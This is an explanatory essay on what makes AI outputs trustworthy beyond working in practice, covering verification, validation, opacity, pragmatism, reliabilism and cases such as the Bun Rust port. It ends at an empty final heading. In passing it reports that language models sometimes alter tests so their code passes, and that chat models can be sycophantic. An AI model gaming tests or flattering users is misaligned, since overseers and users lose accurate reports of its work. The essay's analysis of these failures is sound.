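# Verifying AI outputs: what makes an output trustworthy beyond the fact that it works

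## What it means to verify an AI system's output

Verifying an AI system's output means checking that the output is correct by some stated standard. An output is whatever the system delivers for use, such as an answer to a tax question, a computer program, a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, a mathematical proof or a research result. People often rely on an output without verifying it, simply because it has worked. For example, a program did what its user wanted, or a forecast came out right. This practical success covers only the cases in which somebody has used the output, so the output can still be wrong in a case that has not come up yet. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers disagree about what, if anything, an output needs beyond practical success to deserve trust.

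### The dose program

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to write a program that calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight, and the staff run it for 1,000 patients. The program gives the right dose for patients of 3 kg and above but the wrong dose for anyone lighter, such as a very premature baby. Nobody has seen the error because none of the 1,000 patients weighed less than 3 kg.

The program worked all 1,000 times it was used. The staff gave the doses and nothing seemed wrong, but no one has compared a dose with an independent source, such as the hospital's dosing table. Even if a pharmacist now does so, the table may not be right for the patients on the ward. The hospital might also run the program for years before anyone reads the code and can say why it gives the dose it gives. Knowing that a program works, checking its output and understanding it are separate, so a programmer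 might understand every line before anyone has run it.

The case is artificial, but this kind of defect is common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software in medical devices, described it in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Programs branch, meaning that they carry out different instructions for different inputs, and the guidance warns that branching may hide a defect until long after a product has reached the market. If the dose program has a separate branch for the lightest patients, 1,000 heavier patients never trigger it, and another 10,000 would not either. The agency concluded that testing alone is in most cases not enough to establish that software is fit for its intended use. It repeated the point in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which replaced only one section of the 2002 guidance.

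### Verification and validation

Verifying an output requires a specification, which states the requirements a correct output must meet. For the dose program, the specification could be just 2 mg per kilogram of body weight, with a maximum of 100 mg.

The program could be wrong for small babies in two ways. In one, the hospital's specification contains a proper rule for patients under 3 kg, but the program doesn't follow it. Verification can find this error, because somebody can enter a weight of 2 kg, work out the dose by the rule, and see that the two figures differ. In the other, the specification has a single rule for everybody, although the smallest babies (let us suppose) clear the drug slowly and need less of it. The program follows that rule correctly, so it passes at 2 kg as well as at 20 kg. Comparing it with the specification can't reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in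 the specification. Finding it requires validation, which means asking whether the specification is the one the user needs.

The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the best-known version of the distinction between verification and validation in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). He described verification as asking "am I building the product right?" and validation as asking "am I building the right product?", as quoted in the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

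The FDA notes that many software articles and textbooks use "verification" and "validation" interchangeably. Its definition of validation is also broader than Boehm's question, because it requires evidence both that the specification fits the user's needs and that the software can consistently meet that specification. A manufacturer that follows the FDA's definition therefore does a good deal of verification as part of validation. The narrower senses are more useful for AI outputs because they distinguish a program that breaks the rule from a rule that is wrong, and the two failures need different remedies.

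A check can itself be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a wrong output that the check accepts. Suppose the pharmacist tries the dose program at twenty weights between 3 kg and 100 kg. All twenty doses are right, so the program passes, but it gives the wrong dose at 2 kg. A false rejection is a correct output that the check rejects, as when an automatic test expects the text "4.5 mg" and rejects "4.50 mg". Judging a check requires knowing about both errors, because a useless check can avoid one of them entirely by accepting everything or rejecting everything. The two errors are usually not equally serious. On a ward, a false pass may harm a child, whereas a false rejection may take up an hour of someone's time.

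### Epistemic opacity

Whether anyone understands an output is harder to determine than whether anyone has checked it. Much of the later discussion starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter to whether the result is justified. He also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially epistemically opaque to someone if the kind of being they are makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

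The dose program shows the difference. It is opaque to a nurse who does not read code, but the nurse could learn, and a programmer could go through its forty lines in an afternoon. Nobody can work through the calculations of the AI system that wrote it. A large language model produces each word through billions of arithmetic operations on numbers that training produced and no person chose. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but his reason also applies here. The calculations are too fast and too intricate for people to retrace or follow in practice, even if they divide the work.

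Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide the difficulty of checking a machine's steps into two parts. A person may lack access to the steps because the machine generates and discards them too quickly. Or the person may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning to check each one against the rules in the time a person has. The distinction is useful for AI systems because engineers can solve the first problem without solving the second. If a company logged every operation behind an answer and handed over the log, the reader would be no better able to check the answer.

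Durán and Formanek discuss Julian Newman's objection that this kind of opacity is avoidable because it is a symptom of poor software engineering, and well-built modular software is not opaque. They answer that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides the details of one layer of a system from people working on another. Newman's remedy seems even weaker for a language model, whose behaviour depends on trained numbers that no engineer wrote as modules. But it does apply to much of what such a model produces, since an opaque system can write a clear, modular program that people can study without studying the system itself. They can't do this with a bare prediction such as the single word "benign", which contains no steps to follow.

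### Why AI outputs make these questions pressing

None of these distinctions is unique to AI, but AI first of all increases the amount of output to verify. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million people using ChatGPT every week, mostly to ask for information or practical guidance. If each of them received only one answer a week and one in a hundred answers were wrong, ChatGPT would give seven million wrong answers a week, too many for any group of experts to read.

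Wrong answers are also hard to pick out, because they read like right ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. A model tuned to do well on such tests will guess, and its guesses will be plausible. However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models have a fairly accurate internal estimate of how likely they are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Readers can use that estimate only if the model includes it in its answer.

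Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how well people cope with fluent but wrong advice. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In most conversations the advisor was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first experiment) instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21%. Without that feedback, participants no longer favored the better assistant. The consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

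The experimenters told the model to persuade and allowed it to state falsehoods, so these figures do not show how often ordinary assistants mislead people. They do suggest that people cannot tell good advice from bad by talking to the advisor, and need another source for the right answer. In the dose case, the hospital's dosing table might be that source, but nobody has consulted it. To the nurse who receives it, a wrong dose for a 2 kg baby looks like any other dose, with the same units and the same number of decimal places.

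### Trust in one output and trust in the system

Whether a system can be trusted and whether a particular answer can be trusted are different questions, and a good response to one is often a poor response to the other. Suppose the dose program is wrong only for patients who weigh less than 3 kg, and that they make up one in every 500 future patients. The program will be right for 99.8% of patients, which is excellent for a system, but wrong for every one of the smallest babies. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) makes the same point about trained models in general. At best, such a model has a guarantee about its average performance over cases like those in its training data, and that guarantee does not extend to any particular case.

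It would help users to know which of a model's answers are correct. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust in a model's correctness as depending on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions no better than a coin flip shouldn't be trusted in general. But if it comes with an explanation that lets users identify its correct answers, they can reasonably trust those answers, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged. Similarly, a doctor at the bedside is better off knowing that a model is wrong for patients under 3 kg than knowing only that it is right 99.8% of the time.

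People readily trust an output because they trust the system that produced it. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues had some assistants give correct advice four times in a row and then argue for a false answer. The assistants persuaded the participant in 96% of the conversations where they argued for a false answer. The exact figure should not carry much weight, because there were only 24 such conversations and the experimenters had picked questions on which the participants felt unsure. Still, these participants had been told the right answer after every earlier conversation, and what they had learned about the assistant misled them about its next answer.

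A user can also trust an output without trusting the system that produced it. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes how the developers of LEDA, a library of algorithms, came to this idea. In 1991 they added a program that decides whether a network of points and lines is planar, meaning that one can draw it on paper with no two lines crossing. They had tested it on a small number of networks. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared non-planar, with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. They took some days to find the bug, and afterwards adopted the principle that a program should give a proof of each answer that the user can easily check.

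A certificate is a proof that a program returns with its answer to show that the answer is correct, and it is often very simple. For example, a program might be asked whether the points of a network can be coloured red and blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. If the answer is yes, the program returns the colouring, and the user checks each line. If the answer is no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines, which cannot be coloured this way. The user doesn't need to know how the program found its answer in either case. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes this as transferring trust from a complicated, unverified program to a small, verified checker.

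The checker must also be correct, and even small programs can contain mistakes. Alkassar and colleagues discuss one that checks whether a dating service has paired off as many clients as possible. An earlier published version didn't test whether any client appeared in two pairs, so it could accept incorrect pairings. A certificate also shows only that an output meets the specification. The dose program could print each dose next to the row of the hospital's table it came from, and a nurse could compare the two in seconds. But this comparison would not reveal an error in the table itself, such as a wrong dose for small babies.

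### Five views of what an output needs

Some hold that an output only has to work in practice, so the dose program is good enough for as long as it keeps working. Computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek developed for computer simulations, holds that people are justified in believing an output if a reliable computational process produced it. Others count only a severe test as verification, meaning one that a wrong output would very probably have failed. A fourth group relies on proofs that a machine has checked step by step, for example in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Others hold that an output is trustworthy only when competent, independent people understand it and have tried over time to find fault with it.

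## The view that an output is good enough if it works

People who hold that an output only has to work still care about errors. They think an error that never affects anyone's use of the output isn't worth looking for, and an error that does will show up in use.

### Truth, usefulness and purpose

The American philosopher William James gave this idea its classic form in lectures published as *Pragmatism* in 1907. He defined the true as "whatever proves itself to be good in the way of belief". One of his examples is a starving man, lost in the woods, who finds what looks like a cow path. If he believes there is a house at the end and follows the path, he saves himself. For James, the belief is true because it leads the man where he needs to go.

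James's standard is stricter than it sounds. He meant that a true belief is useful in the long run and on the whole, and he expected a new belief to fit with the others a person relies on. By that standard, a rule that gives 1,000 good doses and then harms a baby would not count as true. Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, was stricter still and tied truth to what inquirers would finally agree on.

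The philosopher of science Wendy Parker has developed a more modest version of this view for scientific models, one that needs no theory of truth. She treats a model as a tool and asks whether it is adequate for a purpose. A map of an underground railway can get distances and directions wrong and still show a passenger where to change trains, but someone deciding whether to walk between two stations needs a different map. A model's adequacy depends on who uses it, how and in what circumstances, and it needs to resemble the world only as far as the purpose requires.

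People who hold this view can also argue that a reliable process, a severe test or a proof is worth having only because outputs that come with one fail less often in use. On this view, requiring one for an output that already does its job adds work and no benefit.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex London defends this view in medicine, where mistakes can kill. Critics often object that doctors should not rely on an AI system whose recommendations nobody can explain. London answers that doctors have long relied on treatments nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. He argues that doctors are right to use such drugs when trials show that patients who take them do better.

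London adds that medical explanations are often less dependable than the results they are supposed to explain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much tissue from the breast as possible, because their theory of cancer implied that this would make a recurrence less likely. Clinical trials later showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing more cancer and dying at a higher rate than those who didn't take the supplements.

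Demanding explanations can lead to more deaths. Suppose an opaque system detects 95% of cancers and one whose reasoning doctors can follow detects 90%. Among 10,000 patients with cancer, a hospital that chose the second system would miss 500 more cases. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance of offsetting benefits.

This is a strong argument against requiring explanations everywhere, but it doesn't establish that working in practice is enough. Surgeons who performed radical mastectomies saw patients recover, but it took a comparison with less drastic treatment to show that the extra surgery wasn't helping. London argues that developers should likewise compare AI systems with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and that hospitals should use each system only for the task tested in those trials. A review of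 the wider debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against letting black-box algorithms act autonomously, but no equally strong case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### "Operational rigor" in AI research

AI developers work largely by trying things and keeping what succeeds. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes "epistemic rigor", which aims at scientific understanding, from "operational rigor", which consists of testing, monitoring and dependable performance. Aircraft engineers also test their products, but they can predict from theory how a wing should behave. Nguyen argues that operational rigor "substitutes" for prior understanding in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies current AI systems. Developers measure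 a system on a benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, and keep the changes that raise the score. They can make rapid progress this way without knowing why a change helped.

But a benchmark is weaker evidence than London's trials. A good trial measures what happens to patients, whereas a benchmark score is only a proxy for how the system will perform later. Once developers optimise for a measure, the measure can stop tracking what they care about. Nguyen gives the example of sycophancy, where a chat model agrees with its users at the expense of the truth. A user who enjoys the agreement may well report that the answer worked.

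### Code as a black box

AI systems write code faster than people can read it, which gives programmers a practical reason to judge it by its results. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a framework in which AI agents repeatedly use a software product, report what breaks and fix it. In Roy's view, a team must either read every line or build tests so rigorous that nobody has to. Roy chooses the tests and compares this approach to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its performance, regardless of how it works inside.

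The tests have to be end-to-end, which means they run the product as a user would and check the result. For software that handles digital currency, an end-to-end test carries out a transaction on a copy of the real ledger and checks that the balances change as they should. Unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, are not enough. Roy reports a case in which 38 unit tests passed while the feature failed completely. Language models also cheat, for example by changing a test so that their code passes it.

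Roy reports at least 1,094 accepted code changes over seven weeks and two products, with no detected regressions (things that used to work and then stopped). The figures are self-reported, for Roy's own framework, and exclude any regressions that the framework's tests could not detect. Other AI models also reviewed every change before it went in, so the tests were not the only check.

### The Bun port

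Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Bun had persistent crashes and memory leaks, many caused by mistakes that the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has a reason to present the project favorably.

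The port added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need around 2,000 hours to read them, or roughly a working year. Sumner relied instead on the following checks before he merged the port, meaning that he made it part of Bun's main code:

- Claude wrote a guide to the translation, other instances of Claude looked for faults in it, and Sumner read it himself.
- Two instances of Claude reviewed every piece of translated code. They saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
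- The Rust compiler had to accept the code. At one point it reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude then fixed.
- Bun's whole test suite had to pass on six platforms. The suite is in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it made 1,386,826 comparisons between an actual and an expected result.
- Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried out commands himself and read a lot of the Rust code beside the original.

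He merged the port on 14 May but was not confident enough to release it. The team then ran 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool. They also began fuzzing the parts of Bun that read source files, feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to find failures. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

Meanwhile, on 17 June, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, that runs on the port. Sumner doesn't date the later checks, so some may have come after this release. In July Willison (2026) looked inside his installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files. Bun (2026) published the first stable Rust version on 20 August.

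The port did well in use. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change in Claude Code, and he lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Prisma, a company that runs software on Bun, ran the same script on both versions. The Zig version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds.

The port also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages, but Rust leaves lines of that kind out of the released program. As a result, the released program silently skipped a step that helps web pages update during development, though the version programmers use for debugging still worked.

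Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks Sumner relied too heavily on the tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million new lines. The 19 regressions partly support him, since the suite failed to catch them. But an existing test suite is unusually well suited to checking a translation, because it already records much of what the new version has to do. Sumner also had the compiler and the reviews, and he expected some regressions. Bun is therefore decent evidence that a team can put code into use without reading all of it, but poor evidence that tests alone are enough. It also helps that most failures in a programming tool are easy to fix.

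### False theories that worked

The main philosophical objection is that false theories have often been successful. In the second century the astronomer Ptolemy placed a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe, and astronomers used his system for some 1,400 years to predict where the planets would appear. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed other successful theories that scientists now reject, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. He was arguing against the claim that the success of science shows its theories to be at least roughly true. His examples also count against inferring that an AI output is correct because it has worked.

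A pragmatist can accept Laudan's list and reply that the user needed only the predictions. An astronomer who wanted to know where Mars would be next month got a good enough answer from Ptolemy's system. James granted that Ptolemy's astronomy was true "within those borders of experience". Parker could call it adequate for predicting positions to the accuracy its users needed. A baker who orders flour by an AI forecast doesn't need to care whether the AI has the right explanation for why people buy more bread on Fridays.

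### New purposes and further work

The view that an output is good enough if it works fails when somebody uses the output for a new purpose. Ptolemy's model of the Moon gives its direction in the sky fairly well, but only by bringing the Moon almost twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others. Somebody who used the model to predict the Moon's apparent size would therefore expect it to look nearly twice as wide at some times as at others, which it plainly doesn't.

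London discusses a medical case with the same structure. A neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually send these patients straight to intensive care, which saves many of them. The prediction is accurate under current practice, but a hospital that used it to decide who could do without intensive care would withhold that care from patients who survive because of it. London's remedy is to use each system only for the decision it has been tested for. That depends on users noticing when the decision has changed, which they can't tell from a risk score alone.

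Using an output as a premise for further work is risky for a similar reason. Ptolemy's system predicts the planets well, but because it holds the Earth still, it also implies that nearby stars show no yearly shift against distant ones, which is false. The Bun port contains a small modern example. Claude copied a counting error from the Zig code, where it could not be triggered in practice. But the new version also lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects hit the new limit, which triggered the error, and Bun crashed.

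Small chances of error also add up when work depends on many outputs. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 outputs to be correct, each has a 99% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The conclusion will therefore usually depend on at least one wrong output, even though someone using the outputs one at a time would rarely encounter an error.

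### The dose program on this view

A hospital that took this view would need a way to notice failures, but it would not need anyone to read the dose program's forty lines or explain its rule. The 1,000 doses are weak evidence that the program works, because the staff saw only that nothing seemed wrong. A patient who gets 20% too much of a drug may show no sign that a nurse would connect with the program. To meet London's standard, the hospital would have to compare how patients fare with the program and with its existing way of setting doses. Roy would have it run the program on invented patients and check each dose against the dosing table.

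The hospital would also have to decide what the program is for. The program is adequate if its purpose is to dose patients of 3 kg and above. But if the staff describe the purpose as "dosing children", its record will seem to cover a 2 kg baby, even though nobody has tried it on a patient that small. They could avoid this mistake, without understanding the program, by listing the weights of the 1,000 patients and not using it for anyone lighter than the lightest of them until somebody has tested it at lower weights.

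## The view that a reliable process justifies trust in its outputs

An output can be right by luck. A thermometer stuck at 37°C gives the correct temperature for a healthy patient, but that is no reason to trust its next reading. Reliabilists therefore trust an output if the process that produced it tends to give correct outputs, even if nobody can follow that process step by step.

### Goldman's process reliabilism

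In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead people to the truth, whereas guesswork and wishful thinking often don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman left the required success rate vague, but it can be lower than 100% and should be well above 50%.

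Goldman compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. An unreliable machine can make one good cup, but if a good cup came from a reliable machine, tomorrow's is more likely to be good too.

Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process behind their belief is reliable. In 1980 Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York, yet most people would say that he isn't justified in believing it. Goldman later replied that people judge beliefs by mental lists of processes they approve and disapprove of, and that clairvoyance resembles those they disapprove of. This may explain why people judge Norman as they do, but it gives him no reason to rely on his power. A hospital with an excellent AI system but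 no information about its success rate would be in the same position.

### From simulations to AI systems

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations in 2018. Since nobody can check all the steps of a simulation, they look for support outside the calculation and name four sources of it:

- Verification and validation, which for simulations mean checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements.
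- Robustness analysis, which means building several different models and seeing which results they share. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, but one had 5% to 10% more infections than the other. The timing is therefore better supported than the size.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful use of the techniques in the simulation.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

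Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, require researchers to have reasons to think these sources are reliable. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers is no more reliable than the program that generates them. Norman has no such reasons, so his belief isn't justified under this requirement. But each reason may need another to support it, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends.

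Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to algorithms, and machine learning in particular, as an alternative to requiring people to see how an algorithm reached its output. By his definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. To achieve this, its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators", such as sound methods, good test results and relevant expertise.

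Durán judges an algorithm's reliability by its propensity to give true outputs, not merely by its track record. He follows the philosopher William Alston, who held that a reliable instrument would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases "if and when they occur". Durán does not argue the point at length, but an example shows why a track record isn't enough. Two dose programs might each have given 1,000 correct doses to patients of 3 kg and above, though only one would also be right for a 2 kg baby. That difference would not appear in their track records.

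The drawback is that nobody can observe a propensity directly. People have to infer it, and Durán's indicators are meant to help.

### Three kinds of indicator

Durán illustrates the indicators with a drug search. In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used an AI system from BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. The system identified baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis.

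One kind of indicator is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and data handling. BenevolentAI's system searches a large network of links between diseases, genes and drugs using best-first search, which follows the most promising path first. Durán counts the method's past success in such searches in the system's favor. Failures count as well, and programmers learned from those of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop an overdose.

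Another kind is scientific practice, meaning how well the algorithm incorporates what scientists know about its subject. The network included the fact that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells, and also inhibits two proteins involved in inflammation. Durán contrasts this with an imaginary version of the system that finds patterns in data without using any of this biology. If it suggested the same drug, researchers should not believe the suggestion until they had fitted it into what they know about COVID-19 and clinical trials had supported it.

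The remaining kind is social acceptance, which Durán calls the "social construction of reliability". It covers the debates, tests and replications through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm's outputs. Other researchers warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients whose immune systems were already weak. Richardson's team largely agreed, but research on the drug continued, and Durán reports that further laboratory tests supported the original suggestion. The debate thus limited the suggestion to some patients, which a single accuracy figure for the system could not have done.

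### The criminal-face classifier

Durán's main example of an algorithm that nobody should believe is a neural network that sorted photographs of men into "criminal" and "non-criminal". *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) contains the paper that caused the controversy and a reply to its critics. Wu and Zhang collected ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or visible scars. They took 1,126 photos of supposed non-criminals from the web. The other 730 came from police sources, and 330 of these showed wanted suspects, who may not have been convicted. Wu and Zhang cropped the photos to the face, converted them to greyscale and trained four kinds of classifier on them. The neural network did best, with 89.51% accuracy and an AUC of 0.954.

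AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a classifier ranks cases. An AUC of 0.954 means that if somebody picks one criminal and one non-criminal at random from the photos, the network gives the criminal the higher score about 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the network labels 95% of the men correctly, because labels also depend on the score above which it labels someone a criminal. For example, suppose two criminals score 0.4 and 0.3 and two non-criminals score 0.2 and 0.1. The AUC is a perfect 1, because both criminals score higher than both non-criminals. But if the cutoff is 0.5, the network labels all four men non-criminal and is right half the time.

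Durán makes this mistake when he reads the AUC as showing that the network classified faces correctly "approximately 95% of the time". The original paper reports an accuracy of 89.51%, so the network was wrong about roughly one man in ten, about twice as often as Durán's reading implies. (He also says that Wu and Zhang modified the network's architecture, but they say they kept the architecture and retrained the network.) Correcting these errors doesn't make the network look more reliable, and Durán's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

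Wu and Zhang tested their result by assigning the labels at random and training the classifiers again. Accuracy fell to 48%, about the level of chance, and they concluded that the network had not simply memorised accidents of a small sample. The test is reasonable evidence against memorising, but it doesn't show what the network had found. If photos from the police differ from photos on the web in some way unrelated to crime, a classifier that relied on that difference would also fall to chance when the labels were shuffled.

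There were probably such differences. The criminals' photos were government-issued portraits, while most of the others had been taken for the websites of organizations such as law firms and real estate companies. Wu and Zhang tried to remove traces of particular cameras, and when they added visible noise to the photos, the network still classified 76.88% of them correctly. But they admit they could not control for the men's social and economic status, and they suspect accuracy would fall if they did.

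Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, show how misleading such a result can be. They trained a simple classifier to tell police mugshots, labelled "criminal", from ordinary face photos in a public collection. It classified 95.86% of the held-out test photos correctly. It then labelled 63% of 689 photos from a third collection criminal, although the researchers expected almost nobody in that collection to have a conviction. The experiment shows that a classifier can score this well by recognising where photos come from, but it doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network did so, because the photos and the classifier were different.

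Durán objects on other grounds, arguing that Wu and Zhang are not justified in believing that somebody is a criminal from his face, however accurate the network is, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances and the network uses nothing from criminology or psychology. But by his own definition, the network would be reliable if it tended to give true verdicts across the relevant range of men, and he would then have to accept its verdicts even if criminologists could not explain them. Bowyer and colleagues' experiment gives a reliabilist a better objection, because it suggests that the accuracy might disappear once all the photos came from one source.

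### The generality problem

Even if the network were as accurate on new photos as Wu and Zhang reported, most of the men it flagged would not be criminals. In their reply, they assume that 0.36% of Chinese men are criminals and that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men. Among 100,000 men, it would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and 6,975 of the 99,640 others, so only 4.39% of the flagged men would be criminals. Wu and Zhang use this calculation to argue against practical use of their method.

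On the same assumptions the network would be right about 93% of all men. When it labels a particular man a criminal, the process behind that label can correctly be described as "classifying men", which is right 93% of the time, or as "labelling men criminals", which is right 4% of the time. Philosophers call the question of which description to use when judging reliability the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) is its best-known statement. The paper's example is a woman who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. Her belief comes from a visual process, a process of identifying trees by their leaves, and a process of identifying trees behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). These processes differ greatly in reliability. Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists say which one counts, their theory is "radically incomplete"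 and has no implications for any particular belief.

Medical AI raises the same difficulty. Suppose a system looks at a phone photo of a mole on the sole of somebody's foot and classifies it as benign with over 99% confidence. The record (with invented numbers) is as follows:

| Process that produced the output | Correct outputs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying any photo of a mole | 9,500 of 10,000 | 95% |
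| Classifying a mole with over 99% confidence | 5,940 of 6,000 | 99% |
| Classifying a mole from a phone photo | 1,700 of 2,000 | 85% |
| Classifying a mole on the sole from a phone photo | 30 of 50 | 60% |

If a doctor requires a success rate of 90%, the output is trustworthy under two of these descriptions and untrustworthy under the other two. Always choosing the narrowest description doesn't help, because the narrowest one covers only this photo. The success rate is then 100% if the mole is benign and 0% if it isn't, so the doctor would need to know whether the mole is benign to know the rate.

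Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle rather than pick processes case by case, give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and make justification depend on the reliability of the process. They argue that everyday categories of process fail because there are too many of them and they are too broad. A quick glance, for instance, can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard but not a belief about how many leaves it has. They argue that scientific categories also fail, because a single act of seeing is an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process at once.

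Reliabilists have answered in several ways. Michael Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem, so the problem gives no special reason to reject reliabilism. Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that one version is specific to process reliabilism. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) explains Juan Comesaña's proposal that the relevant process depends on what a person bases the belief on. On that approach, it would matter whether the doctor relied only on the system's verdict or also considered the mole's location. No proposal has won general acceptance, although Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still ranks reliabilism among the leading theories of justification.

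Doctors can do reasonably well without a general solution by using the narrowest group that differs from the others for a plausible reason and contains enough cases to measure. Soles are a good candidate because skin there is unusually thick and the system may have seen few examples, whereas there is no similar reason to separate photos taken on Tuesdays. Fifty photos are not many, but with 30 correct, the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 72%, well short of what the doctor requires.

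This advice works for moles, but it relies on evidence about which differences matter, so Conee and Feldman would not count it as a solution. They warn against a "pseudo-reliabilism" that sorts beliefs by whether they are based on adequate evidence and then calls the ones that are "reliable". Such a theory explains justification by evidence rather than by reliability.

### Whether the indicators add evidence

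Computational reliabilism faces a similar objection. Durán says that his indicators have a "reliability-conferring property", but doesn't explain what this property is or how it works. He also doesn't say how much weight each indicator should have or what to do when they conflict. If a reliable algorithm is just one that competent people built with good methods and that their colleagues accept, calling it reliable comes close to repeating that people have reason to trust it.

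The charge is fair if the indicators are supposed to make an algorithm reliable. It is less serious if the algorithm's success rate makes it reliable and the indicators are only evidence of that rate. We can then judge each indicator like other evidence, by asking whether it would probably have been different if the algorithm had been unreliable. High accuracy on photos from a new source passes this test, since Bowyer and colleagues' classifier failed badly on such photos. The use of best-first search is much weaker evidence, because a program can search efficiently through a network full of mistakes.

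Social acceptance is not always good evidence that a process is reliable. Bowyer and colleagues discuss another face classifier, by Hashemi and Hall, with a reported accuracy of 97%. The paper passed peer review at a journal with a well-regarded publisher. Critics then pointed out a fault that anybody could find in the description of the data: all the "criminal" photos were mugshots from one collection, and all the "non-criminal" photos came from others. One of the two later told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed with the journal to retract the paper.

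### Human-AI teams

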